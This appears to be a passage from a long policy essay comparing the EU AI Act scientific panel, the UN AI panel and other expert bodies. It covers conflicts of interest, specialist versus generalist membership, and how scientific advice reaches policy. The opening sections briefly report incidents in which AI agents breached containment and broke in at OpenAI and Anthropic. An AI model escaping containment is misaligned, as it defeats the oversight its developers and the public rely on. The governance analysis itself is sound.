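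The AI Office was already asking about containment before the panel met. After the meeting, the panel's members contributed more specific questions to the office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents themselves. The office asked the companies for every case in which a model had breached containment, whether any had affected the EU, and what they had since changed in their safety practices, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. One Italian report, Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, says the office sent its requests on the panel's advice, but the Commission's own account says only that the panel contributed questions.

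The request for every case is a good one because the companies had chosen which incidents to disclose, and nobody can use a few published examples to work out how often models escape. It is the sort of request an experienced evaluator would make, but someone without technical knowledge might also have thought of it, and the Commission has not said which members proposed what.

Companies have to take these formal requests more seriously than a UN brief because the requests can lead to an investigation and eventually a fine. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report that Constantin cites.

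The weak point is legal, because some lawyers argue that the AI Act exempts research and testing, the stage at which the agents escaped. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the Act, say this gap leaves Europeans unprotected, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans*. The Commission replies that the Act does apply once a model escapes its tests and affects the EU market. A court may have to decide what the law covers. The panel's knowledge of how models behave won't settle that question, and Finck's expertise is more useful there than Hobbhahn's.

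Access to models is another limit, because even excellent evaluators can't say much about a model the EU hasn't been able to run. It took the EU months to test Mythos, one of Anthropic's most powerful models, after the US government restricted its export, and an official admitted that the same could happen again.

The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. Its members discussed how to start work in five areas: evaluations; cyber risk; harmful manipulation and social risks; chemical, biological and nuclear risks; and loss of control. The AI Office also invited them to propose topics of their own. The Commission mentioned no qualified alerts or published opinions in its report of the meeting.

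An alert is meant to tell the Commission about a danger and unlock its powers. An alert over the summer's incidents would have added little, because the Commission already knew about the danger and was using those powers. The alert system will be tested when a danger arises that the companies have not reported.

### How much the comparison can tell

| | EU panel | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 60, of whom 50 are from EU or EFTA countries | 40, from 37 countries |
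| Main purpose | Help the AI Office enforce the AI Act | Give all governments a shared account of the evidence |
| Power over companies | Can issue alerts and ask the AI Office to demand information | None |
| First meeting or appointment | Appointed 1 June 2026 | First met in March 2026 |
| First public response to the incidents | Special meeting on 9 October | Published brief on 21 September |
| Known output by the end of November | Questions for OpenAI and Anthropic | A report on seven domains and a brief |
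| Effect so far | Its questions went into formal requests | Support from Guterres and wide press coverage |

The UN's broad panel was quicker than the EU's specialist panel and published far more, but that doesn't show that it did better. The UN panel exists to publish, and it had a three-month head start, a secretariat and a finished report to build on. It would probably still have published first if the two panels had swapped members and nothing else had changed. The EU panel exists to advise an office that works largely in confidence, so much of its members' work would not appear in a table like this one.

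It is also hard to tell which panel's work will matter more. Two companies have to answer a question in an EU legal request, while a UN brief goes to 193 governments that can ignore it.

The two panels overlap, since Bengio co-chairs one and sits on the other. If both turn out to be right or wrong about loss of control, they may not have reached that view independently. The memberships also differ less than the labels "specialist" and "broader" suggest, because the EU panel includes lawyers, an economist and two former politicians, and the UN panel includes specialists in AI safety.

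The record suggests that a panel's access to evidence can matter as much as its members' skills. The UN panel could comment on the OpenAI incident because METR had investigated it. The EU panel may learn more if the companies answer fully, but its members must keep confidential details to themselves.

Waiting will make the two panels only slightly easier to compare, because neither has yet made a prediction that can be scored. The UN members declined to estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and the EU members have published no forecasts. The UN panel will publish its next annual report for a conference in May 2027, and the EU panel's first term runs until the middle of 2028. If both panels forecast how many AI companies will report another escape by the end of 2027, governments would have their first direct evidence by early 2028 of which panel judged the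 risk better.

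## Do frontier specialists come with ties to AI companies?

Many frontier specialists have ties to AI companies, because it is hard to learn how the newest models behave without help from the companies that build them. METR could investigate the OpenAI break-ins only because it had access that most researchers lack. The UN panel noted in its July report that computing power, data and engineering talent are held by "a handful of firms in a handful of countries" (quoted in McNeil 2026, *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*).

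Someone who wants hands-on experience can join one of those firms, test its models from outside by agreement, or do research that it pays for. University researchers don't necessarily avoid these ties. Oweke wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that industry funds AI research heavily, which skews it towards commercial uses and away from the study of effects on society. A government that picks members for their frontier experience will therefore tend to get people with ties to AI companies.

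Ties to AI companies can hurt a panel even if they never affect anyone's judgement. The InterAcademy Partnership is an international network of science academies, and its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* warns that allegations of bias can undermine a report however competent the panel was.

### Money, jobs and opinions

A member has a financial conflict if the panel's advice could change what they earn or own. Shares in an AI company are the clearest example, but consulting fees and research grants can also create one. A professional conflict comes from a job or position. An employee of a model maker may own no shares and still hesitate to sign a finding that their manager will read. Oweke notes that some large technology firms have been accused of suppressing unfavourable research by their own staff.

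Intellectual conflicts of interest come from a person's own work and can arise without any money from a company. Someone who has spent five years developing a test for dangerous capabilities has a reason to believe that the test matters, and would find it awkward to tell a minister that it doesn't.

### Counting conflicts in medicine

Nobody has counted the intellectual conflicts of interest on an AI panel, but Brems, Wagner and colleagues (2023) counted them among doctors in *Intellectual conflicts of interest among cardiology and pulmonology clinical practice guidelines*. They examined 39 treatment guidelines that North American and European heart and lung societies published in 2018 and 2019. A guideline author had a conflict if they had written a study that the guideline reviewed, published an editorial for or against one of its recommendations, or served on an earlier panel on the same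 subject. The researchers compared each author's publications with the guideline's references, ignoring studies cited only in its introduction or conclusion. Two reviewers searched separately for the editorials and earlier guidelines.

Of the 737 authors, 64% had at least one such conflict. The figure was 71% for doctors who specialise in the guideline's field, 47% for doctors from other fields, and 14% for methodologists, who specialise in weighing evidence and turning it into recommendations, though there were only 42 methodologists. Nearly every guideline that named its chairs had at least one chair with a conflict.

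The gap between experts and methodologists comes partly from the definition of a conflict. The most common conflict was having written a study that the panel reviewed, and people become experts by doing studies. Methodologists rarely run heart trials, so they were unlikely to have that conflict. The count would also miss a methodologist's attachment to a favourite system for grading evidence. The figures are better used to estimate how many people a strict rule would exclude. A medical society that excluded everyone with an intellectual conflict would lose about seven in ten of its specialists.

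Brems and colleagues did not test whether guideline authors with conflicts of interest gave worse advice, and they call the effect on recommendations unknown. They found that authors had usually written editorials agreeing with the recommendations and seldom any opposing them. The authors may have written their own opinions into the guidelines, or the societies may have chosen people whose opinions were sound.

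It is easier to see that conflicts of interest make others less willing to accept a panel's advice. The main professional society of American family doctors refused to endorse a 2017 guideline on high blood pressure, largely because the people who wrote it had intellectual conflicts. By the same tests, most well-known frontier specialists would have conflicts as soon as their panel discussed published work on evaluating models.

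### The UN panel's ties

Four members of the United Nations' scientific panel hold their main posts at large American technology companies. They appear to be the members listed at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce on the UN's *Panel Members* page. Counting only American firms leaves out another member, who co-founded the Spanish company Multiverse Computing, and Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the Russian bank Sberbank.

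These ties gave the panel little inside knowledge of the incident it examined in September, because no member works at OpenAI or Anthropic. The member from Microsoft runs a laboratory in Kenya that applies AI to social problems, and Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind leads research that includes healthcare. Only the entry for Maximilian Nickel of Meta mentions frontier AI. So a government can accept a conflict of interest and still not get a frontier specialist.

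A second complaint concerns the panel's donors. On 25 September 2026, four days after the panel published its brief on OpenAI, the British news outlet Byline Times published an investigation, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026). It reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the companies it was assessing, including OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

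The panel's funders are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. In July Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the panel had not published the amounts, any conditions attached to the money, or declarations of individual members' interests, but added that this was "not evidence of capture". Ahmed's allegation goes further, but a tie to a donor who also financed an AI company does not show that anyone softened a finding.

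According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. A disclosure rule assumes that members will have some conflicts, so this policy is compatible with acknowledging them. But the *FAQ* doesn't say that the public can read the disclosures, which outsiders need to do to check whether members are independent.

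The brief is ambiguous evidence of company influence. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticised the panel for treating the break-ins mainly as a problem with how models behave, when they thought the real failure was the company's security and oversight. They also thought the panel should have relied more on ordinary legal liability. A panel too friendly to companies might write such a brief, but so might researchers with no company funding who have spent years studying how models go wrong. The panel also wrote that the agents' behaviour followed from "deliberate corporate choices", and it discussed liability, which a captured panel would have had reason to avoid.

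Barral's public remarks show how hard it is to infer bias from an employer. On the day the panel released the brief, a reporter asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had warned that the people building AI thought it might wipe out humanity within a few years. Barral, a Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. The reply could be read as a company defending its product. At the same event, however, Ressa, who has no post at an AI company, also criticised how people talk about AI risk, and Bengio said that shouting loudly was a problem because others could shout too.

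### Rules that keep people out

The EU's rules would have kept all four of those UN members off its own panel. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars experts from being employed by an AI provider, or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, at any time during the two-year term. Members must also declare any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise them, including those of close family, and update the declaration when their circumstances change. The Commission publishes these declarations with the members' biographies, and the AI Office can dismiss anyone who breaks the rules.

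The ban extends well beyond frontier companies. The AI Act's definition of a provider, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers companies, public authorities and other bodies that develop AI systems. A lawyer who advises a small maker of recruitment software could breach the ban despite having no experience with frontier models.

The ban is also limited in that it covers employment and contracts but not shares, which members only have to declare. The European Food Safety Authority, which assesses food risks for the EU, goes further. Its *Trusted science* describes unconditional restrictions on food industry employees and on people who hold financial investments. The difference matters in AI because companies often pay staff partly in shares, which employees can keep after leaving.

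The AI Act tells the AI Office to "actively manage" conflicts of interest on the panel. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, wanted a stricter approach. In ICCL's 2024 letter to the Commission, *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*, Kris Shrishak and Johnny Ryan argued that officials must eliminate conflicts because they cannot manage them. They wrote that companies had spent years funding think tanks and academics to influence regulators indirectly. They also cited a March 2024 judgment in a pharmaceutical case as a sign that companies will successfully challenge decisions if the experts behind them aren't objectively impartial. They suggested that, if too few people without conflicts applied, applicants with conflicts could sit on the Advisory Forum instead.

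The UN system already uses that kind of separation. Its telecommunications agency convened an AI for Good Global Commission in July, and Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission* lists Amazon's chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic among the members. Their company ties are obvious, so a government using this approach can hear what people inside the companies know without asking the public to treat them as independent.

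Shrishak and Ryan's two main claims are in tension. They say companies have captured much of academia, which should make it hard to find sixty experts without company ties, yet they told the Commission that it would have little trouble. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told the Commission that advanced expertise on these risks is scarce worldwide. The Commission filled all sixty seats under its ban on employment and contracts, mostly with academics. This shows that a limited ban is workable, but not what the panel lost by excluding people working on next year's models unless they first left their jobs.

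### Rules for people who stay

Expert groups can instead admit people with ties to AI companies and limit the influence of those ties. Tucker and colleagues compared the disclosure rules of other international scientific bodies, and the AI panels' rules can be compared with these.

| Body | How it handles members' interests |
|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Publishes each member's form in a searchable database |
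| World Health Organization | Discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Members disclose in confidence, and a standing committee reviews the forms |
| EU Scientific Panel | Bans employment by and contracts with AI providers, and publishes each declaration |
| UN AI panel | Requires members to disclose, but had published no individual declarations with its July report |

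A public database lets journalists and rivals find ties that officials have missed. Confidential review may get franker answers, but it requires the public to trust the committee. Tucker and colleagues preferred individual public declarations for the UN panel, but said disclosure was not enough by itself. They also wanted a standing committee with the power to make members stand aside, and a balance of interests among each text's authors. Governments collectively set the climate panel's rules on conflicts but left the AI panel's unsettled.

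Recusal works best on narrow questions. A Google employee can leave the room while a panel discusses one Google model, but would have to miss most of the work on a report about frontier AI in general. Recusal for intellectual conflicts is harder still. Brems and colleagues found that authors had recused themselves in only four of the 39 guidelines, and never because of an intellectual conflict. If every author with such a conflict had done so, the typical guideline would have lost two-thirds of its authors.

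Recusal can also distort a vote. If an alert from the EU panel needs 31 of the 60 votes whoever takes part, and ten members stand aside, the alert needs 31 of the remaining 50 votes, or 62%. Each recusal then has the same effect as a vote against the alert, and the people who stand aside may be those who know the model best. The Commission can avoid some of this by considering conflicts earlier, when it chooses the rapporteur and up to two contributors for each task.

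Zenner thought a panel could be impartial as a group if enough members had no ties. That depends on how the group reaches its conclusions. If the four company employees on the UN panel each underestimated some risk by 20 percentage points because of their jobs, and the panel averaged forty estimates, they would lower the result by only 2 points. But the UN panel looks for broad consensus, and four determined members might get a sentence weakened, as industry members of the High-Level Expert Group reportedly did with "red lines". They would not have a veto, since the July report included a statement that no member endorsed every point.

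Balance also requires conflicts that push in different directions. Brems and colleagues note that a financial conflict probably biases a person only in favour of the product involved, while an intellectual one can push either way. A panel can include both a researcher known for warning about AI and one known for doubting such warnings. It is harder to find a company that would profit from stricter rules on every model maker. Staff of rival companies might balance each other on whether one firm's model is dangerous, but not on whether all firms should face more testing. Zenner's standard is therefore more reasonable for intellectual conflicts than for financial ones.

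### Evaluators and former employees

Independent evaluators are the obvious replacement for company staff, and the EU panel has several. They can know a great deal about current models without working for the companies that make them. However, they often need a company's permission to test a model before its release, and a company may be slow to invite back someone who embarrassed it. The AI Office can reduce this dependence by using its legal powers to obtain records. The UN panel has no such powers, so it has a better reason to want insiders. The EU's ban covers contracts between a provider and the expert, but it is less clear whether it covers contracts with the expert's employer. The declaration should at least reveal them.

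The other option is to appoint former laboratory staff. The EU's rule applies only during the term of office, so past employment doesn't disqualify anyone, and two members of the EU panel, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI. People like them know how a company decides that a model is ready, which published papers rarely explain. But they may still own shares in their former employer or owe it confidentiality, and their knowledge goes out of date quickly. If a model can be obsolete in six months, someone who left a laboratory on the day of appointment could be four generations behind by the end of a two-year term.

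Leaving an AI company doesn't make a person neutral either. Someone who resigned because the company seemed reckless may be right, but will bring that judgement to the panel. This is an intellectual conflict of interest that pushes towards more alarm, and barring company employees from the panel doesn't address it.

So the two groups fill much of the gap, mainly on how to test a model and how companies work. They help less with models that no outsider has seen yet. To learn about those, a panel has to question the company, which it can do without giving it a seat.

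### Generalists have employers too

Choosing policy generalists changes the conflicts of interest more than it removes them. Neznamov's field is AI governance, and he chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics, so he is closer to a policy expert than to a model builder. When the General Assembly appointed the panel, Ukraine's representative expressed "serious reservations" about Russia's nominee, citing a management role at a state-owned bank and links to other Russian institutions. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records the objection only as a concern about a potential conflict.

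Critics of company influence also have funders. Tucker and colleagues disclosed that grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation support their laboratory. They also recommended that the UN panel build on the EU AI Act, so a sceptic could make the same complaint about them that they made about the panel. That complaint would be weak without evidence that the grants affected their argument, and the same standard should apply to an evaluator with a company grant.

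Shared ties to other institutions also matter. According to the University of Cambridge, five members of the EU panel, including its chair, are current or former members of one research centre, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. The centre is not an AI company and the shared membership is not improper, but a request for a company's records needs the support of twenty panel members, so these five could supply a quarter of it.

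The EU requires experts to declare all of these interests but bans only ties to AI providers. An economist whose main client is a hospital chain, or a professor whose ministry is trying to attract a data centre, can serve as long as they declare the connection.

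## Can one group stay close to both policy and frontier development?

Rules against company ties keep a panel at a distance from the laboratories, while regular work with officials draws its members towards policy. Zenner's complaint about Europe's earlier expert groups implies that people who get closer to either policy or frontier development drift away from the other. This is mostly true of individuals. A group can divide the work between its members, but then someone has to understand both policy and the technology.

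### What pulls the two worlds apart

An evaluator who spends two days a week in meetings with officials has three left for testing models. She also misses office conversations, where people hear about failed tests weeks before anyone publishes them. Officials have their own networks, and learn through conversation which clause a minister is ready to drop.

People in policy and frontier development also use the same words differently. To a lawyer in Brussels, "systemic risk" is a category in the AI Act that brings legal duties. An evaluator may take it to mean a dangerous model capability that she can measure, and a central banker will think of one bank's failure bringing down others. The three could agree on a sentence containing the term and only later discover that they meant different things by it.

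Knowledge of particular models also goes out of date much faster than knowledge of how a ministry drafts a regulation. An official could probably resume most of their old job after two years at a laboratory, but a specialist could not do the same after two years in government. A mixed group will therefore tend to drift towards policy unless someone keeps its technical knowledge current.

Specialists earn trust through work that other specialists can check, while officials earn it by being discreet and reliable. An adviser who keeps a company's secrets for the government has less to publish, and one who simplifies for a minister may annoy former colleagues.

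### Credible, relevant and legitimate

The standard account of this problem comes from research on the environment and farming. In *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), Cash, Clark and colleagues argued that scientific advice is more likely to lead to action when it is credible, relevant and legitimate at the same time. Advice is credible if people think it meets scientific standards. It is relevant (the paper's term is "salient") if it arrives in time and bears on a decision that somebody has to make. It is legitimate if people think the process was fair and took account of their interests.

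All three are judgements about the advice, and they vary from person to person. A state's geological survey may look highly credible to state officials, who know it employs the best geologists. Local landowners may dismiss the same survey because its staff don't know their land.

*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002), a working paper, gives examples of advice that failed because it lacked just one quality. Governments largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment, a large scientific review, because it addressed questions that had little interest for them. In the early years of the UN's climate panel, developing countries began to doubt its work because few of their own scientists took part.

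Cash and colleagues concluded that advice has to reach a minimum on credibility, relevance and legitimacy, and that doing very well on two won't make up for failing the third. Suppose a government rates reports out of ten on each quality and rejects any report that scores below 5 on one of them. It would reject a report that scored 9 for credibility, 9 for relevance and 2 for legitimacy, and use one that scored 6 on all three, even though the first has the higher total. On this view, a panel already full of famous researchers gains little from adding another, but may gain a lot from a member whom a sceptical group trusts.

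Improving one quality of a group's advice can weaken another. If officials help to choose the questions, the answers will be more relevant, but outsiders may suspect that politics has influenced the science. Scientists who exclude officials protect their credibility but risk answering questions that officials don't need answered. Inviting more interest groups makes the process fairer, but can shift its focus so far that the original audience loses interest.

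The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2024), a Washington think tank, saw the same conflicts in international reports on AI. It argued that including everyone makes the work slower and its purpose less clear, while relying on peer-reviewed research excludes companies' most current information. It concluded that no single effort could meet every need and that several should run in parallel.

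But the conflicts aren't inevitable. Cash and colleagues also found steps that improved all three qualities, such as bringing scientists from poorer countries into a study dominated by rich ones. These scientists supplied missing knowledge, raised questions that mattered to their governments and made the process fairer.

#### The people in the middle

A useful case is a water project in south-west Nebraska, where farmers pump from a shrinking aquifer. Farmers and state officials chose the questions, such as what would happen if the district capped pumping or farmers switched from corn to wheat. Federal geologists built the model and had other scientists review it, and local technicians measured the wells. The manager of the water district and a county adviser employed through the state university translated between these groups. Both answered to more than one side; the manager, for example,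 was accountable to local voters and state agencies.

In parts of Texas nobody played this role. By the late 1990s several water districts were ready to restrict pumping, but they had weak links with university and government scientists and no model they could use to persuade their voters.

The comparison doesn't prove that the go-betweens made the difference, since districts where farmers and scientists already got along may have found it easier to appoint go-betweens. The Nebraska project also began in the 1970s, so it had decades to build trust, and it dealt with an aquifer that changes slowly. The theory explains whether people accept and use a report better than whether the report is accurate, because people can find a report credible, relevant and legitimate even when it is wrong.

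### Learning to talk like a specialist

The go-betweens in Nebraska had to understand hydrologists without being hydrologists. Harry Collins and Robert Evans, sociologists at Cardiff University, call this ability interactional expertise. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) defines it as fluency in the spoken language of a specialism, which a person can acquire by spending enough time among its practitioners without doing their work. People who can do the work have what Collins and Evans call contributory expertise. Collins and Evans think that peer reviewers, committee members and managers of technical projects all depend on the interactional kind.

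Collins was his own first test case. From the mid-1990s he spent about ten years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. He went to nearly all their conferences and spent more time with them than with other sociologists, but he still couldn't do their calculations or help build their equipment.

Collins used this fluency in a 2000 argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, an American project to build detectors four kilometres long. Barish told him that a 40-metre prototype had already reduced noise enough and that the full-size machine needed only its extra length. Collins asked whether the prototype had run in the same configuration, with recycled laser light. It had not, and Barish conceded that the change could bring new noise, though he thought dealing with it would be hard work rather than a fundamental obstacle. Collins was drawing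 on the arguments of a disaffected scientist in the project, but he knew enough to ask the right question. A policy adviser equally fluent in AI would ask a company whether its testers had the tools and time that a real attacker would have.

#### Two imitation games

To check whether he understood the field, Collins took part in an imitation game, a version of the test Alan Turing proposed for computers. He and a gravitational-wave physicist each answered seven technical questions in writing, and nine other physicists tried to tell which answers were his. Seven couldn't decide and two picked Collins as the physicist. The test was easier for him in some ways, because the rules banned mathematical questions and the organisers edited out obvious differences of style.

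Collins repeated the exercise in 2015, when he had been attending only about one meeting a year, and reported the results in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016). This time there were eight questions. Markers who didn't know who had written each answer scored it from 1 (does not know the subject) to 4 (knows it), so the maximum was 32.

| Who answered | Score from four gravitational-wave physicists | Score from two social scientists |
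|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists (average) | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three physicists and astronomers from the same department (average) | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work (average) | 17 | 19 |

The neighbouring physicists did only slightly better than the social scientists, although one of them had attended seminars in the field and read its papers for review and policy committees. They were roughly what Zenner would call generalists, able scientists close to the field who had not spent years with its specialists. On this test, time spent among the specialists mattered more than a degree in the same subject.

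The right-hand column should worry anyone who appoints a panel. The two social scientists without special knowledge gave everybody much the same score. Two physicists from other fields also marked the answers, and one gave marks that were close to random. Officials who choose frontier specialists from applications are in a similar position unless someone who does frontier work helps them.

The samples are tiny, and Collins took part, marked answers and wrote the account. Nobody has published a similar test of policy advisers on frontier AI. It would be easy to run, since a few evaluators could write eight questions about testing models and mark anonymous answers from both groups.

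#### How the skill fades

Collins found that his knowledge was out of date through a question about what noise a detector would avoid if engineers built it underground. He thought the main problem was wind changing the density of the air, and that the physicists had got it wrong. Over the previous ten years, however, physicists had become more concerned about ripples in the ground. Collins fell behind over a decade, but an adviser on AI who had stopped talking to evaluators could be as far behind within a year.

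Collins thought he could repair gaps of that kind with a few emails. He found it much harder to keep up with whom to believe. In 1996 he asked around the field about a paper by Joe Weber, an early pioneer, and found that only he had read it. To an outsider the paper looked as if it might win a Nobel prize, but the physicists had stopped taking Weber seriously. The messages Collins kept from the first two days after the first real signal arrived in September 2015 came from 45 people, and he roughly knew only 20 of them. A few years earlier he would have known about 40.

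When a laboratory reports that its model is safe and a former employee disagrees, a government needs to know which of them has a record of exaggerating. A briefing can explain the test they are arguing about, but it can't easily convey this.

Interactional expertise also doesn't qualify a policy generalist to replace an evaluator, even if the generalist has learned to question one well. Collins once tried to use what he had learned to work out principles for analysing the physicists' data, and ended up in a heated argument with them. He later described the attempt as futile and perhaps misguided.

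### Two bodies side by side

The EU handled this trade-off by splitting the work between two groups. The Scientific Panel follows the models, and the 174-member Advisory Forum provides breadth. In this respect the EU has been more careful than the British government, which never set up an outside group of economists alongside SAGE.

The forum first met on 19 June 2026. At its second meeting, on 16 November, members elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Nunes Santos, an executive at a Portuguese data analytics company, represents commercial ones. The members also adopted rules of procedure and split into groups to discuss AI companions or AI agents.

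The forum took five months to get that far. In that time, the panel had helped to question OpenAI and Anthropic. This difference is roughly what we would expect from the Carnegie Endowment's argument about breadth and speed. But the panel, unlike the forum, had formal powers and an emergency to respond to.

The two bodies look only loosely linked so far. The panel's chair and vice-chair told the forum about their work and discussed how the bodies could help each other, and the AI Office briefed members on new capabilities and incidents. Splitting the work means that neither body has to understand everything, but the officials in the AI Office do. If the panel wants stricter tests for agents and the forum reports that small firms can't afford them, those officials will have to judge both claims. Unlike the go-betweens in Nebraska, who answered to both sides, they are accountable only to the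 Commission.

### Specialists who hold the pen

Specialists, officials and stakeholders worked together much more closely on the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models. The AI Office organised the process, and thirteen independent chairs and vice-chairs ran four working groups and wrote successive drafts. Nearly a thousand people from companies, universities, campaign groups and governments could comment.

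The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs included people from both technical work and policy. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on companies' internal governance, and Alexander Peukert, a law professor, co-chaired the group on transparency and copyright. The vice-chairs included Nitarshan Rajkumar, a computer scientist who had helped set up the British government's AI safety work, and Markus Anderljung, who worked on policy at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Several of them already worked with both laboratories and ministries and were not purely engineers or administrators, so the code's success, if it was one, doesn't show that engineers should write policy.

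The drafters published the final text on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the 2 May deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Zenner credited the vice-chairs with much of this adoption. They may deserve it, since a company is more likely to accept a testing rule from someone who knows what the test involves. But companies had a strong reason to sign no matter who had written the code, because those that didn't still had to prove by other means that they were complying with the law. Campaign groups also complained that model makers had better access to the drafters than they did. In Cash and colleagues' terms, the code may have gained relevance but lost some legitimacy.

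### Three leaders in California

California tried a much smaller group. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made developers of the largest models legally responsible for preventing catastrophes. He then asked three people to lead a working group on frontier models. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford had served on the national computing task force, Jennifer Chayes was dean of computing at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge on the state's supreme court, was president of the Carnegie Endowment. A team of researchers did most of the writing, and one of its lead writers, Rishi Bommasani, was also a vice-chair for the EU code.

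They published a draft in March 2025 and the final report in June. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state collect reports of dangerous incidents, that the law protect employees who raise concerns, and that independent parties test models. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the vetoed bill, then amended a narrower bill along these lines, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after his veto. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require outside audits.

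Twelve months from appointment to law is fast for an advisory group. Having only three leaders probably helped, because a group that small can settle a paragraph in one call. It also helped that they were respected in different fields, so legislators could trust the former judge on what a statute can do, and engineers could trust the two computer scientists.

Their success is weaker evidence of good judgement. Newsom had already shown that he wanted something milder than the first bill, and he chose the leaders. Li had publicly opposed that bill and had founded an AI company, so she had both an intellectual and a financial stake. A report that recommended the vetoed bill again would probably have had no effect, whatever its merits. The group also stopped after one task, so it never had to keep its knowledge of the models current for longer than a year.

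### Technical staff inside government

A government can also employ the specialists itself. Britain did this with the taskforce that overtook its AI Council in 2023 and is now the AI Security Institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese institutes as technical bodies inside government that focus on the safety of advanced AI and have no power to regulate. Their main work is testing models.

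By late 2024 the British institute had dozens of researchers, including some of the world's best AI safety specialists, while its American counterpart had about a dozen staff. In November 2024 the two institutes published joint results from tests they had run on an Anthropic model before its release. By 2025 the British institute was advertising a technical team of more than 100.

Permanent staff avoid several of the pressures on a part-time adviser. Testing new models is their main job, which keeps their knowledge current, and they work near the officials who need their results. Some conservation researchers favour a similar arrangement. *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary* lists having scientists work inside resource management agencies as one way to connect research to decisions.

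But the institutes became specialised by design. Araujo and colleagues report criticism that the institutes focus on one area, may neglect others such as fairness, bias and innovation, and duplicate the work of standards bodies. Some critics also worry that the institutes' closeness to industry, though productive, could affect their impartiality. Without regulatory powers, an institute depends on companies' goodwill for early access to models.

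Such an institute changes which outside advisers the government needs, but it doesn't replace them, since they can speak more freely. If the government already employs 100 people who test models, it can give more advisory seats to people who know hospitals, courts and labour markets, and keep a few specialists to check the institute's work.

### Layers

Before the UN created its AI panel, researchers at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative published a design that put closeness to policy and closeness to frontier development at different levels. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) describes a council of 40 member states at the top. A committee of 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to government or industry would sit below it, along with four working groups of 15 to 20 specialists each. The groups would cover capabilities and risks, effects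 on the economy and society, access to AI, and the UN's development goals.

Company knowledge would come in at the lowest level, through working groups that could each include up to three people with ties to industry or civil society. Separate advisory councils for industry and for civil society would also talk regularly to the expert committee. Governments could add dissenting footnotes to the annual report, but changing its wording would take a two-thirds vote of the council.

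Morse and colleagues proposed that some seats on the expert committee go to specialists who would chair working groups. Other seats would be general, and their holders might draft the annual report, which has to combine the findings of all four groups. This is one of the few proposals that describe what generalists on an AI panel would do.

The design also addresses a later complaint from Dignum and her colleagues at Umeå, who thought the UN panel had given too much weight to frontier AI without explaining why. Fixed working groups would have guaranteed some space to the other subjects. But a fixed structure can also give too little attention to a surprise such as the summer's escapes, which would have fallen to one group out of four. That group could still have issued a short report without waiting for the annual one.

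The UN didn't adopt the Oxford system. The Oxford committee's rules would have kept out the four members of the UN panel who work for large technology companies. The system would have involved 75 to 100 experts and a council that met three times a year, and might well have taken longer than the UN panel did to publish a first report. But governments that had voted for a report would have found it harder to ignore.

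The International AI Safety Report uses a simpler layered arrangement. Independent experts write the report, with Bengio as chair and support from Britain's institute. A separate panel of representatives from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD advises him on its content and promotes the findings at home, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page. This gives governments a formal voice while leaving the writing to specialists. The first full report came out in January 2025, in time for a summit in Paris, though that doesn't show that governments acted on it.

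### The right mix depends on the task

Other industries offer some evidence on which jobs need specialists. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied how outsiders check companies in nine fields, mostly in the United States, and found that government bodies that test complex products themselves employ a higher share of technical specialists. At the Food and Drug Administration, which assesses medical devices, more than 70% of the auditing staff are specialists. Where a public body only supervises private auditors, it can rely more on generalists, who check the auditors' procedures rather than the technology.

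Their estimates for seven American regimes fit this pattern only loosely. Government takes a larger part in the auditing in the first three rows, which are the regimes they ranked highest for the seriousness of the risk and the dominance of a few companies.

| What the public body oversees | Auditing staff | Share who are technical specialists |
|---|---|---|
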